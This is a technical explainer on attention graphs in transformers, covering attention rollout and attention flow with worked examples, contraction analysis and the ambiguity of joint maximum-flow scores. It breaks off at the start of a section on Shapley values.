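# Attention graphs: tracing how information moves between input tokens in a transformer

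## What is an attention graph?

An attention graph is a diagram of how information moves between the tokens of a text inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Each node stands for one position in the text at one layer of the network, and each edge has a number showing how strongly one position draws on another. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) joined the attention weights of all its layers into one graph in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* to estimate how much each input token contributes to a prediction. They proposed two ways to compute scores from the graph. Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path, and attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes.

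People had been reading attention weights as explanations well before that, usually one layer at a time, because the weights are easy to extract and draw. But above the first layer, the weights no longer refer to input tokens. Understanding why requires knowing the parts of a transformer layer.

### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its place in the sequence. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. The original transformer had six layers and vectors of 512 numbers; BERT-base, a text model used in much of the research below, has twelve layers. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. Every layer has exactly one hidden state per token, so the hidden state at position 3 in layer 5 corresponds to token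 3, but it can also contain information from other tokens.

Each layer consists of two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves content between positions, and several attention heads do this side by side. A head computes three shorter vectors from every hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position $j$ and divides by the square root of the key's length. It then applies the softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1. These shares are the attention weights. The head averages the value vectors in these proportions:

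$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) works through an example with three tokens, "refund", "order" and "please". The attention weights at the final position are about 30.9, 44.0 and 25.1 percent, respectively, and the output there is the average of the three value vectors in those proportions.

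The attention matrix $A$ contains all the weights of one head. Each row belongs to a position that receives content, and each column to a position that supplies it. Each row sums to 1, but a column need not, and its sum can be far more than 1 if many positions draw on the same source. The original model had eight heads per layer, and so eight such matrices. Abnar and Zuidema average them into one for simplicity. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) do the same in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* and point out that the rows of the averaged matrix still sum to 1.

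The layer then adds the heads' output to the position's previous vector. This addition, called the residual connection, carries the position's own content forward whatever the attention weights are. A position therefore contributes to its own next state both through the diagonal entry $A_{ii}$ of the attention matrix and through the residual connection, which does not appear in the matrix.

The feed-forward sublayer follows attention. It is a small network that transforms each position separately, and it has its own residual connection. Normalisation steps rescale the vectors to control their size. The original transformer normalised after each addition. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), modern models normalise before each sublayer instead, and some, such as Llama 2, use a simpler variant that rescales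 a vector without centring it first.

Attention is the only part of a transformer layer that moves information from one position to another; the feed-forward sublayer and normalisation act on each position separately. A graph built from attention alone can therefore serve as a partial map of how information moves between tokens. Biccari and colleagues state that attention matrices cannot describe the exact evolution of the hidden states, since the value vectors, the normalisation and the feed-forward sublayer all change the information that travels along an edge.

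The two main forms of transformer are encoders and decoders. In an encoder, such as BERT, every position may attend to every other. In a decoder, which generates text, a causal mask sets the weights on later positions to zero, so each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues combined the two, but most language models today use only a decoder. In both forms, the prediction usually comes from a single readout position. In a language model this is the last token, and in BERT-style classifiers it is an extra classification token (CLS) added to the input. Some models have no single readout position. For example, the model that Biccari and colleagues study, which predicts a person's age from metabolic measurements, averages the final hidden states of all positions.

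### Why one layer's attention map does not point to input tokens

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether the missing verb of a sentence should be singular or plural. In "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key", not "cabinets". The model gets 96 percent of sentences right. Above the third layer, the attention weights of the CLS position are almost uniform, so someone who looked only at the last layer would conclude that every word mattered about equally. But in layer 1 the position of the missing verb attends mostly to "key", and in layer 3 CLS attends mostly to the position of the verb. Content from "key" can thus reach CLS in two steps, even if CLS puts little weight on the position above "key".

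In layer 1, each column of the attention matrix corresponds to an input token, so a weight of 0.4 on column 2 is a weight on token 2. In layer 2, the same column corresponds to the hidden state at position 2, which already mixes information from the tokens that position attended to in layer 1. By layer 6, each column corresponds to a hidden state that has been through five layers of this mixing.

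Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how quickly information from different tokens mixes across layers. They ran 408 examples from a paraphrase corpus through BERT-base and computed how sensitive each hidden state is to a small change in each input vector. They then scaled these sensitivities into shares that sum to 1 for each hidden state. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent at layer 6 and 10.7 percent after the last layer. A position's own token usually remained the largest single contributor, but in the last two layers another token contributed more at 30 percent of positions. The shares are rough estimates because they rest on a linear approximation of the network.

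Input tokens can often be identified from the final hidden states, even after mixing. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map from these states back to the input vectors and picked the nearest token in the same sentence, which recovered 93 percent of the tokens. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a much stronger result for generative models, that different inputs lead to different hidden states, and gives an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input text from them. The hidden states therefore still contain the input information, but a single layer's attention map does not show which input token it came from.

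*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) gives a more pessimistic reading. It uses the term "token continuity" for the assumption that a deep hidden state still corresponds to the token below it, and reports that this assumption fails because, by the middle layers, hidden states are much less similar to their original input vectors. This is compatible with the 93 percent figure. Brunner and colleagues also found that direct similarity to the input vectors fell steadily after layer 4, and only the trained map recovered the tokens. At least in BERT, the network seems to re-encode a token's identity more than erase it. Another result in *LLMs Explain't* is harder to explain away. When the researchers shuffled the token vectors, swapped positions and added noise to the attention computation, the attention maps still looked linguistically sensible, so a sensible-looking map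 is weak evidence of anything.

### Nodes, edges and paths

The attention graph records the mixing at every layer. For a text of $n$ tokens and a model of $L$ layers, it has one node $(i, l)$ for each position $i$ at each layer $l$ from 0 to $L$. The nodes at layer 0 are the input tokens, and all the others are hidden states. An edge leads from $(j, l-1)$ to $(i, l)$ with weight $A^{(l)}_{ij}$, the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$ in layer $l$. Every edge runs from one layer to the next, so the graph has no cycles. The edges here point upward, in the direction information moves. Abnar and Zuidema draw them downward, from the attending position to the position it attends to, with the same weights.

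Abnar and Zuidema represent the residual connection by adding weight to the vertical edges, which join each position to itself one layer up. Without this extra weight, the graph would understate how much each position keeps of its own content.

A path is a chain of edges, one per layer, from an input token to a hidden state. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) shows the paths for a three-token text, where three paths connect an input token to a second-layer hidden state, one through each position in the first layer. With $n$ tokens and $L$ layers, $n^{L-1}$ paths connect an input token to a final hidden state. For the twelve layers of BERT-base and a 58-token input, the average length in the experiments of Brunner and colleagues, that is about $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ paths. These are too many to list one by one, so any usable method needs a shortcut.

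Abnar and Zuidema distinguish two easily confused quantities. "Embedding attention" is the weight that one position gives to a hidden state in the layer below, and it can be read directly from the model's attention matrix. "Token attention" is the weight that a position effectively gives to an input token. Above layer 1, no matrix in the model contains this weight, so one has to calculate it from all the paths between the two nodes, and the result depends on the rule used to combine the weights.

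Terminology varies between papers. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (2025) uses "attention graph" for a single graph that merges all heads and layers. Other work keeps the layers separate but defines the edges differently. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) uses "attribution graph" for a graph whose nodes are positions at each layer and whose edges measure causal contribution. *Harmonic Circuit* (2026), which studies models that generate music, weights each edge by how much subtracting the source's contribution shrinks the receiving vector.

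### Input attribution and faithfulness

Scores for the readout position are a form of input attribution, which assigns each input token a number for its importance to one prediction. Ferrando and colleagues describe several families of attribution methods. Gradient-based methods take derivatives of the output with respect to the input vectors. Perturbation-based methods remove or alter a token and measure how the prediction changes. Attention graphs belong to a family that estimates how much the positions mix in each layer and then combines these estimates across layers.

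These methods all produce a heat map over the text, which can be convincing without being accurate. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. The paper describes a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People who used it would make better decisions, since the more convincing highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would be unrelated to the model's computation.

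The verb example carries the same risk. A heat map that highlights "key" will look right to anyone who knows English grammar, even if the model got the answer some other way. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. One alternative is to erase the tokens that the heat map ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong somewhere. Heat maps also rely on the assumption that tokens contribute independently of one another. The tokens in "not good" do not, and a heat map can't show this because it gives each word only one number.

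Some researchers make more limited claims about attention graphs. Biccari and colleagues, for example, treat rollout as a description of how attention spreads content through the layers, and they decline to call it a faithful attribution of the whole model.

### Three tokens and two layers

An encoder with three tokens, two layers and a readout at position 3 is small enough to draw in full. Suppose its attention weights, averaged over heads, are as follows.

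| Receiving position | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, position 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Layer 1, position 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Layer 1, position 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Layer 2, position 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The sources in the layer 1 rows are the input tokens, and in the layer 2 row they are the hidden states that layer 1 produced. Positions 1 and 2 have no layer 2 rows because nothing they compute in that layer reaches the readout. A real softmax never returns exactly 0, so the zeros stand for weights too small to matter.

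On paper, the graph has three dots at the bottom for the tokens, three in the middle for the hidden states after layer 1, and one at the top right for the readout. Two arrows enter each middle dot, and three arrows run from the middle row to the top. Six paths lead from the tokens to the readout:

- Token 1 has two paths, through hidden state 1 (weights 0.8, then 0.4) and through hidden state 2 (0.6, then 0.4).
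- Token 2 has three, through hidden state 1 (0.2, then 0.4), hidden state 2 (0.4, then 0.4) and hidden state 3 (0.6, then 0.2).
- Token 3 has one, through hidden state 3 (0.4, then 0.2).

The layer 2 row gives hidden states 1 and 2 equal weights of 0.4, but this doesn't mean that tokens 1 and 2 contribute equally. Hidden state 2 draws more on token 1 than on token 2, and hidden state 3 draws more on token 2 than on token 3.

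These are raw weights, without the residual connection. Adding it would put more weight on the vertical edges, from each token to the hidden state above it and from hidden state 3 to the readout. All of those edges are already in the graph, so it would still have the same six paths.

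## How does attention rollout combine the layers?

Attention rollout treats the weight on each edge as the share of a position's information that arrives along that edge. If position 3 takes 40 percent of its content from a hidden state, and that hidden state takes 80 percent of its content from token 1, then 32 percent of position 3's content comes from token 1 by that route. Abnar and Zuidema therefore multiply the weights along each path and add up all the paths that join the same two nodes. Matrix multiplication does both at once, without listing the paths individually.

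### From attention weights to one matrix

The calculation starts by averaging the heads of each layer into one matrix $A^{(l)}$. It then mixes this matrix with the identity matrix $I$, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere and stands for the residual connection. Finally, it multiplies the adjusted matrices of all the layers, with the last layer on the left:

$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\,\hat{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

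Row $i$ of $R$ contains the score of every input token for the final hidden state at position $i$. With two layers, the entry for position $i$ and token $j$ is $\sum_k \hat{A}^{(2)}_{ik}\hat{A}^{(1)}_{kj}$, where each term corresponds to the path through hidden state $k$. Each further layer adds another such sum. The rows of each adjusted matrix sum to 1, so the scores in each row of $R$ also sum to 1.

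Abnar and Zuidema derive the factor of one half by writing the effect of attention on the hidden states $V$ as $V_{l+1} = V_l + A V_l = (A + I)V_l$. The rows of $A + I$ sum to 2, so halving the entries turns them back into shares that sum to 1. The derivation doesn't measure how much the attention sublayer adds to a hidden state. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, write rollout with $I + A$ and skip the halving. This multiplies every score by $2^L$ but leaves their proportions unchanged, so both versions assume that attention and the residual connection contribute equally.

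Abnar and Zuidema state that rollout takes computation proportional to $L n^2$ for $L$ layers and $n$ tokens, which is the amount needed to compute the scores for one readout position. The calculation starts with the readout's row in the top layer and multiplies it by each lower layer's matrix in turn, down to the input, with $n^2$ multiplications at each step. Computing the full matrix $R$ takes about $n^3$ multiplications per layer with ordinary matrix multiplication. For a 58-token text in BERT-base, one row takes about 37,000 multiplications and the full matrix about 2.1 million, both far less computation than listing the paths. The one-row calculation is also enough for a model that averages its final hidden states, starting from a row in which every entry is $1/n$.

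### The three-token example

Mixing the example's attention weights with the identity matrix halves every weight and then adds 0.5 to each vertical edge.

| Receiving position | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, position 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Layer 1, position 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Layer 1, position 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Layer 2, position 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The six paths now have these weights:

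- Token 1: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 through hidden state 1 and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 through hidden state 2, which makes 0.24.
- Token 2: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 through hidden states 1, 2 and 3, which makes 0.34.
- Token 3: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 through hidden state 3.

Rollout gives (0.24, 0.34, 0.42), which ranks token 3 first and token 1 last. Multiplying the same raw attention weights without the residual term gives (0.56, 0.36, 0.08), which reverses the ranking.

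Any two weights that sum to 1 can replace the two halves. In this example, the order changes twice as attention's share rises.

| Attention's share | Residual's share | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 (rollout) | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

Token 3 ranks first until attention's share reaches about 0.57, token 2 ranks first from there to 0.75, and token 1 ranks first above that. Setting the share to one half is therefore an assumption about the model that affects which token ranks first in this example. It may also be a poor assumption. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) found in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* that other positions supply about 19 percent of what a BERT-base attention block passes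 on, while rollout's formula implies about 49 percent.

In each layer, information either moves through attention or stays in place through the residual connection. Multiplying out the brackets shows that the assumption gives every combination of these options across $L$ layers the same weight, $2^{-L}$. The example has two layers, so there are four combinations. Staying in place twice gives the scores (0, 0, 1), using attention only in layer 1 gives (0, 0.6, 0.4), using it only in layer 2 gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and using it in both gives (0.56, 0.36, 0.08). Their average is (0.24, 0.34, 0.42).

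Twelve layers give 4,096 combinations of attention and residual steps, and only one takes the residual connection at every layer, leaving a token's content in place. The residual connections alone therefore assign about 0.02 percent of a position's total score to its own token. This helps explain why Abnar and Zuidema saw the residual connections fade from their rollout maps in the higher layers.

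### What averaging the heads hides

If one head at a position puts all its weight on token 1 and another puts all its weight on token 3, averaging them gives each token a weight of one half. Two heads that both split their attention evenly between those tokens would give the same average, so the averaged matrix no longer shows that the heads attend to different tokens.

Rollout averages the heads in each layer, then multiplies the layers together. The result equals the average over every possible sequence of heads, one from each layer, all with the same weight. A model with six layers and eight heads per layer has 262,144 such sequences. Rollout gives a path through head 2 in the first layer and head 7 in the fourth the same weight as any other, even if head 7 doesn't use what head 2 wrote.

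Following each head separately through the layers would not solve this, because each layer mixes the outputs of its heads before passing them to the next. To study one head, Abnar and Zuidema multiply that head's attention matrix by the head-averaged rollout of the layers below. *There is More to Attention* (2025) keeps the heads separate throughout a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. It then suppresses values close to each head's mean and adds up the heads, giving more weight to those with strong peaks. This is meant to keep heads with flat attention from diluting the strong signals of others. *GMAR* (2025) also argues against treating all heads equally and uses gradients to weight them.

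A simpler change is to take the largest or smallest weight across heads instead of the mean. *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging* (2023) reports that averaging highlighted the entire image. It used the maximum instead because the maps were much simpler and of comparable quality. *Predicting Depression and Anxiety Risk in Dutch Neighborhoods from Street-View Images* (2024) uses a pipeline by Gildenblat that offers all three options and can also discard the lowest weights before drawing the map. The study discarded the lowest 80 percent, a step that accounts for much of the sharpness of such maps.

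The choice of how to combine heads matters even for a single row. If two heads have the weights (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), their mean is (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), which makes token 3 four times as important as token 2. The minimum keeps only tokens that every head attends to. Here it is (0.1, 0.1, 0), which removes token 3 and makes token 2 as important as token 1.

Taking the minimum can also unintentionally change the residual weight. The resulting row sums to 0.2 instead of 1, so if the code adds the identity matrix before rescaling the row, attention's share falls from one half to one sixth. With the maximum, the row sums to 1.8 and attention's share rises to 64 percent.

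Software packages differ on these points, so results that two papers call "attention rollout" can come from quite different calculations. PyHealth, a library for models of patient records, supports only the mean. OpenXAI Project's *attn rollout* takes the minimum by default and discards 90 percent of the attention values.

### Why the receiving position matters less with depth

In a deep model, rollout can give nearly the same scores to every receiving position. The adjusted matrices are row-stochastic, which means their entries are nonnegative and each row sums to 1. Multiplying a set of score rows by such a matrix replaces each row with a weighted average of the whole set. These averages can't be further apart than the rows that went into them, and are usually closer together.

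Biccari and colleagues measure how far apart the rows are with the Dobrushin coefficient, a quantity from the theory of Markov chains. For a row-stochastic matrix $P$ it is

$$\kappa(P) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |P_{ij} - P_{kj}|,$$

half the total difference between the two most dissimilar rows. It is 0 if all rows are the same and 1 if two positions have no source in common. In layer 1 of the example, the adjusted rows of positions 1 and 3 are (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.3, 0.7), and the coefficient is 0.9.

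The coefficient of a product is never larger than the product of the coefficients. For a single layer, Biccari and colleagues show that $\kappa(\hat{A}) \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \kappa(A))$. If $\kappa(A)$ stays below some fixed number smaller than 1 in every layer, the coefficient of the whole rollout must shrink exponentially towards 0. Softmax keeps $\kappa(A)$ below 1 in each layer, but the values could approach 1 in higher layers, so exponential decay isn't guaranteed and has to be measured. Half of the weight in each row of $\hat{A}$ comes from the identity matrix, so one layer can't reduce the coefficient by much more than half when the input has many tokens.

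Their main theorem states what a small coefficient implies. Let $v$ be the average of the rows of $R$, and let $\Pi$ be the matrix in which every row is $v$. Such a matrix has rank one, because a single row determines all of it. Then

$$\kappa(R) \;\le\; \max_i \sum_j |R_{ij} - v_j| \;\le\; 2\,\frac{n-1}{n}\,\kappa(R).$$

The upper bound follows from the definition. The gap between row $i$ and the average row is the average of its gaps to all $n$ rows. The gap between row $i$ and itself is zero, and each of the others totals at most $2\kappa(R)$. When $\kappa(R)$ is tiny, every position therefore has almost exactly the scores in $v$, so rollout gives the same answer about which tokens matter for the readout as for any other position.

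Biccari and colleagues tested this on their age-prediction transformers, which have one token for each of 72 metabolic and clinical variables. They trained models of 3 to 20 layers, with three runs at each depth, and averaged the rollout matrices over the people in the test set. The table shows some of the results beside $2^{-L}$, the value $\kappa(R)$ would take if all positions had identical attention rows in every layer and only the residual distinguished them. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in age that the model explains.

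| Layers | Measured $\kappa(R)$ | $2^{-L}$ | Test $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.694 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0078 | 0.687 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 | 0.692 |
| 15 | 0.000054 | 0.000031 | 0.686 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 | 0.689 |

The coefficient falls by a factor of about 100,000 while the accuracy barely changes. It stays within a factor of two of $2^{-L}$, so the speed of the decay mostly reflects the residual weight of one half that rollout assumes. With a residual weight of 0.8 and identical attention rows, a 20-layer model would have a coefficient of about 0.012 instead of one in a million.

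Contraction also reduces the influence of the upper layers on the scores. Once the product of the lower layers has nearly identical rows, the layers above can only average those rows, which gives nearly the same row again. If that product has a coefficient of 0.00076, no attention pattern in the layers above can change the scores by more than about 0.0015, summed over all tokens. The early layers can therefore almost entirely determine how a deep rollout ranks tokens.

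The coefficient is 0 whether the common row $v$ is flat or puts all its weight on one token. Biccari and colleagues therefore compared $v$ in trained and randomly initialised models. They summed the absolute differences between $v$ and a uniform row, which can total almost 2. The sum was between 0.13 and 0.16 for the trained models and about 0.018 for the random ones, so the trained models' rows were less even but still fairly close to uniform. The rankings these rows produced were moderately stable, with rank correlations of roughly 0.65 to 0.80 between training runs.

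The researchers reported contraction coefficients only for the trained models, so their experiment can't show whether training strengthens contraction. They warn that rank-one structure alone is not evidence of learning. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) supports this warning with an experiment that used no model, in which products of randomly sampled row-stochastic matrices also approached rank one as the number of factors grew.

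Large image models contract too, but more slowly. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, computed rollout for three sizes of DINOv2, a family of vision transformers, and averaged it over 512 images. The coefficient was 0.093 and 0.075 for the two 12-layer models and 0.0022 for the 24-layer one. People use the 24-layer model's patch representations to label individual pixels and estimate depth, which would be impossible if all the patches had nearly the same representation, as a coefficient of 0.0022 would imply if taken literally. The near-collapse is therefore a property of the rollout matrix, and the parts of the network that rollout leaves out must be keeping the patches distinct.

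Rola also examined how tight the layer-by-layer bound is. If two tokens attend only to each other, their attention rows don't overlap, so $\kappa(A) = 1$ and the bound on the coefficient after the residual adjustment is also 1. But the adjusted rows are both (0.5, 0.5), so the true coefficient is 0. The bound is exact only if, for some pair of rows that differ the most, each of the two positions attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it.

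This condition held among the image patches of the three DINOv2 models in all but 10 of 24,576 combinations of image and layer. In transformers for tabular data, it held in only 11 to 44 percent of cases. Even for DINOv2, the bound on the whole rollout was five to thirty times too high, mainly because the coefficient of a product is usually much smaller than the product of the coefficients. A low bound therefore proves that the rows are nearly identical, but they may also be nearly identical when the bound is high.

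### The same scores for every output class

Chefer and colleagues point out that rollout gives the same scores for every output class. It uses only the attention matrices from one run of the model, not the classifier that turns the readout into class scores. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the heat maps for "dog" and "cat" are therefore identical. PyHealth's rollout function accepts a target class for compatibility with other methods, but ignores it.

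*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes rollout as an estimate of what each patch contributes to the CLS position, regardless of which class scores highest. The study doesn't apply rollout to Swin, a vision transformer that has no CLS token and computes attention within local windows. Rollout doesn't always need a CLS token, since Biccari and colleagues used it on models that average their final positions. The windows are a harder problem because their separate attention matrices don't describe a route between every pair of patches.

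Rollout scores are also never negative, so a word that makes the predicted class less likely still gets a positive score if the readout draws on it. In a film review that a model correctly labels as negative, "beautiful" can score as high as "tedious", and the scores alone don't show which word supported the label.

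## How does attention flow use maximum flow, and are its scores well defined?

Attention flow uses the same graph as rollout, including the averaged heads and residual adjustment, but it treats each weight as a limit instead of a share. An edge with weight 0.4 can carry up to 0.4 units of information. A token's score is the largest amount that could travel from it to the readout position. Abnar and Zuidema describe this as the maximum possibility of a token's identity reaching the higher layers.

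The scores are well defined when the calculation handles one input token at a time, as Abnar and Zuidema intended. Some later papers compute the flow for all tokens at once. The total flow is still well defined, but its division among the tokens usually isn't. This has led to a dispute about whether the scores are Shapley values, a concept from game theory.

### Capacities and maximum flow

A flow network is a directed graph in which every edge has a capacity, one node is the source and another is the sink. A flow assigns an amount $f_{uv}$ to the edge from $u$ to $v$, subject to two conditions:

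$$0 \le f_{uv} \le c_{uv}, \qquad \sum_u f_{uv} = \sum_w f_{vw} \quad \text{for every node } v \text{ except the source and the sink.}$$

The capacity constraint, on the left, limits the flow on each edge to its capacity $c_{uv}$. Flow conservation, on the right, requires the flow into a node to equal the flow out of it. The value of a flow is the total amount that leaves the source, and a maximum flow is one with the largest possible value.

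Attention flow treats the attention graph as a flow network, with the residual-adjusted weights as capacities, an input token as the source and the readout as the sink. Abnar and Zuidema send the flow the other way, from the hidden state down to the token, but reversing every edge doesn't change the maximum flow.

A classic algorithm finds a path from the source to the sink on which every edge has spare capacity, sends as much flow along it as the edge with the least spare capacity allows, and repeats until no such path remains. It can also undo part of an earlier choice by sending flow back along an edge. The result can be checked using the max-flow min-cut theorem, by which the maximum flow equals the smallest total capacity of any set of edges whose removal separates the source from the sink.

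In attention flow, a single path can carry only as much as its smallest edge weight. A chain of twelve edges, each with weight 0.5, can therefore carry 0.5, while rollout multiplies the weights and gives the same chain about 0.0002. Lengthening a path doesn't reduce how much it can carry unless an added edge has a smaller weight than the others.

Adding up what the paths carry is harder than in rollout because paths that share an edge also share its capacity. Suppose three paths could carry 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on their own, but all three end in the same edge, which has capacity 0.5. Together they can carry 0.5, not 0.6. The method therefore needs a maximum-flow algorithm and can't simply sum the capacities of each path's narrowest edge.

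### One input at a time

In the three-token example, the six paths have these weights under the two rules.

| Path to the readout | Edge weights | Rollout (product) | Attention flow (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1, hidden state 1 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| Token 1, hidden state 2 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Token 2, hidden state 1 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Token 2, hidden state 2 | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
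| Token 2, hidden state 3 | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| Token 3, hidden state 3 | 0.7, 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.6 |

With only two layers, the paths from any one input token share no edges, so the token's maximum flow is the sum of each path's smallest edge capacity. Attention flow gives scores of (0.4, 0.6, 0.6), so tokens 2 and 3 tie, whereas rollout gives them 0.34 and 0.42. Token 2's flow comes through three paths with modest capacity, while token 3's comes through a single path with high capacity.

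These scores sum to 1.6, so they aren't shares of a total. Each is calculated separately, as the most that one token could send if it had the whole network to itself. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, warn that the absolute values have no meaning and that only comparisons between tokens in the same layer of the same model make sense.

A token's attention flow is never lower than its rollout score, because the amounts that rollout sends from that token along each edge satisfy the capacity limits and flow conservation. The score also can't exceed 1, because the edges into the readout have a total capacity of 1.

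That ceiling can bring the scores close together. Suppose there are ten tokens and three layers in which every position attends equally to all ten. Rollout gives the readout's own token about 0.21 and each of the others about 0.09, because the residual connection adds weight to the readout's own position. Attention flow gives them 1 and 0.95 respectively. Abnar and Zuidema saw a similar effect in their trained model, where attention flow identified a set of important tokens but did not distinguish sharply among them. They consider this looseness useful because rollout's strictness rests on simplifying assumptions.

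### What it costs

Abnar and Zuidema give the running time of attention flow as $O(d^2 n^4)$ for a model with $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, compared with $O(d n^2)$ for rollout. They don't derive the figure for attention flow, but it is easy to reconstruct. The graph has about $dn$ nodes and $dn^2$ edges, and good general maximum flow algorithms take time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of edges, which is $d^2n^3$. Running one once for each of the $n$ input tokens gives $d^2n^4$.

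Doubling the length of the text therefore multiplies the amount of computation by 16, compared with 4 for rollout. For 58 tokens in BERT-base, $d^2n^4$ is about 40,000 times as large as $dn^2$. Both expressions leave out constant factors, so the ratio doesn't predict running times.

Metzger and colleagues suggest shrinking the graph when the calculation takes too long, either by skipping some inner layers, averaging the attention weights of neighbouring layers, or merging tokens such as "predict" and "ed" into one node. Each of these can change the scores.

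On short texts, the difference in running time is small enough to ignore. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) timed fourteen methods on a ten-word sentence in *Generalized Attention Flow*. Rollout took 0.15 seconds and their version of attention flow took 2.3 seconds, about the same as several methods that don't use the graph. Their version computes one flow for all tokens instead of repeating the computation for each token, and newer algorithms can do this in time almost proportional to the number of edges. But the number of edges grows with the square of the text length, and they name running time on long inputs as their method's main limitation.

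### All inputs at once

To compute a joint flow, one adds an extra source node with a high-capacity edge to every input token and finds a single maximum flow from that source to the readout. Each token's score is the amount of flow that passes through it. This is a different problem from computing a separate maximum flow for each token, because the tokens must share the capacity of the edges above them.

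In the example, the maximum joint flow is 1.0. The three edges into the readout have capacities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the tokens can fill all of them in many ways. If the algorithm tries token 2's paths first, tokens 1, 2 and 3 send 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. If it leaves token 2 until last, tokens 1 and 3 have already filled every edge into the readout, and the three tokens send 0.4, 0 and 0.6.

Both are maximum flows, and so is any weighted average of the two. Token 2 ranks first in one and last in the other, so its score can be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. Token 1's score can range from 0.1 to 0.4, and token 3's from 0.3 to 0.6.

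The top of each range is the token's separate score. The bottom is how much the total would fall if the token were absent. For token 2 this is 0, since tokens 1 and 3 can fill the readout's edges without it. The joint scores are unique only if the separate scores add up to the joint total. Here they add up to 1.6 instead of 1.0, so the joint scores are not unique.

Rollout is one of the maximum joint flows. It sends no more through any edge than the edge's weight, it conserves flow because each row of the adjusted matrix sums to 1, and its scores add up to 1, the most that the readout can receive. Its scores of (0.24, 0.34, 0.42) fall within the three ranges. Without a further rule, joint attention flow allows infinitely many sets of scores, including rollout's.

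The ambiguity arises because paths compete for capacity. *A Complete Characterization of Convexity in Flow Games* (Xiao, Zhang and Fang, 2026) shows when a network has no such competition, meaning that every path from source to sink can carry its full capacity at the same time. It requires, among other things, that paths never branch again after they merge. An attention graph with three or more layers violates this requirement, because each hidden state in the first layer draws on several tokens and feeds several positions in the next layer, and softmax never sets any of those weights to exactly zero. So some paths in such a graph compete whatever the model has learned.

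Azarkhalili and Libbrecht demonstrated the problem on real models. They built the joint network in two equivalent forms, with the edges pointing up in one and down in the other, and ran a maximum-flow calculation on both. The total flow was the same, but the individual flows differed for every combination of text length and depth they tried. The token scores also differed for all of their test sentences, even though the model and text were the same.

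### The Shapley value

Game theory has a standard way to divide a joint result among the people who produced it. Call the contributors players, any group of them a coalition, and let $v(S)$ be what coalition $S$ achieves on its own. Imagine that the players arrive one at a time, and note how much each adds to those already there. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders of arrival:

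$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

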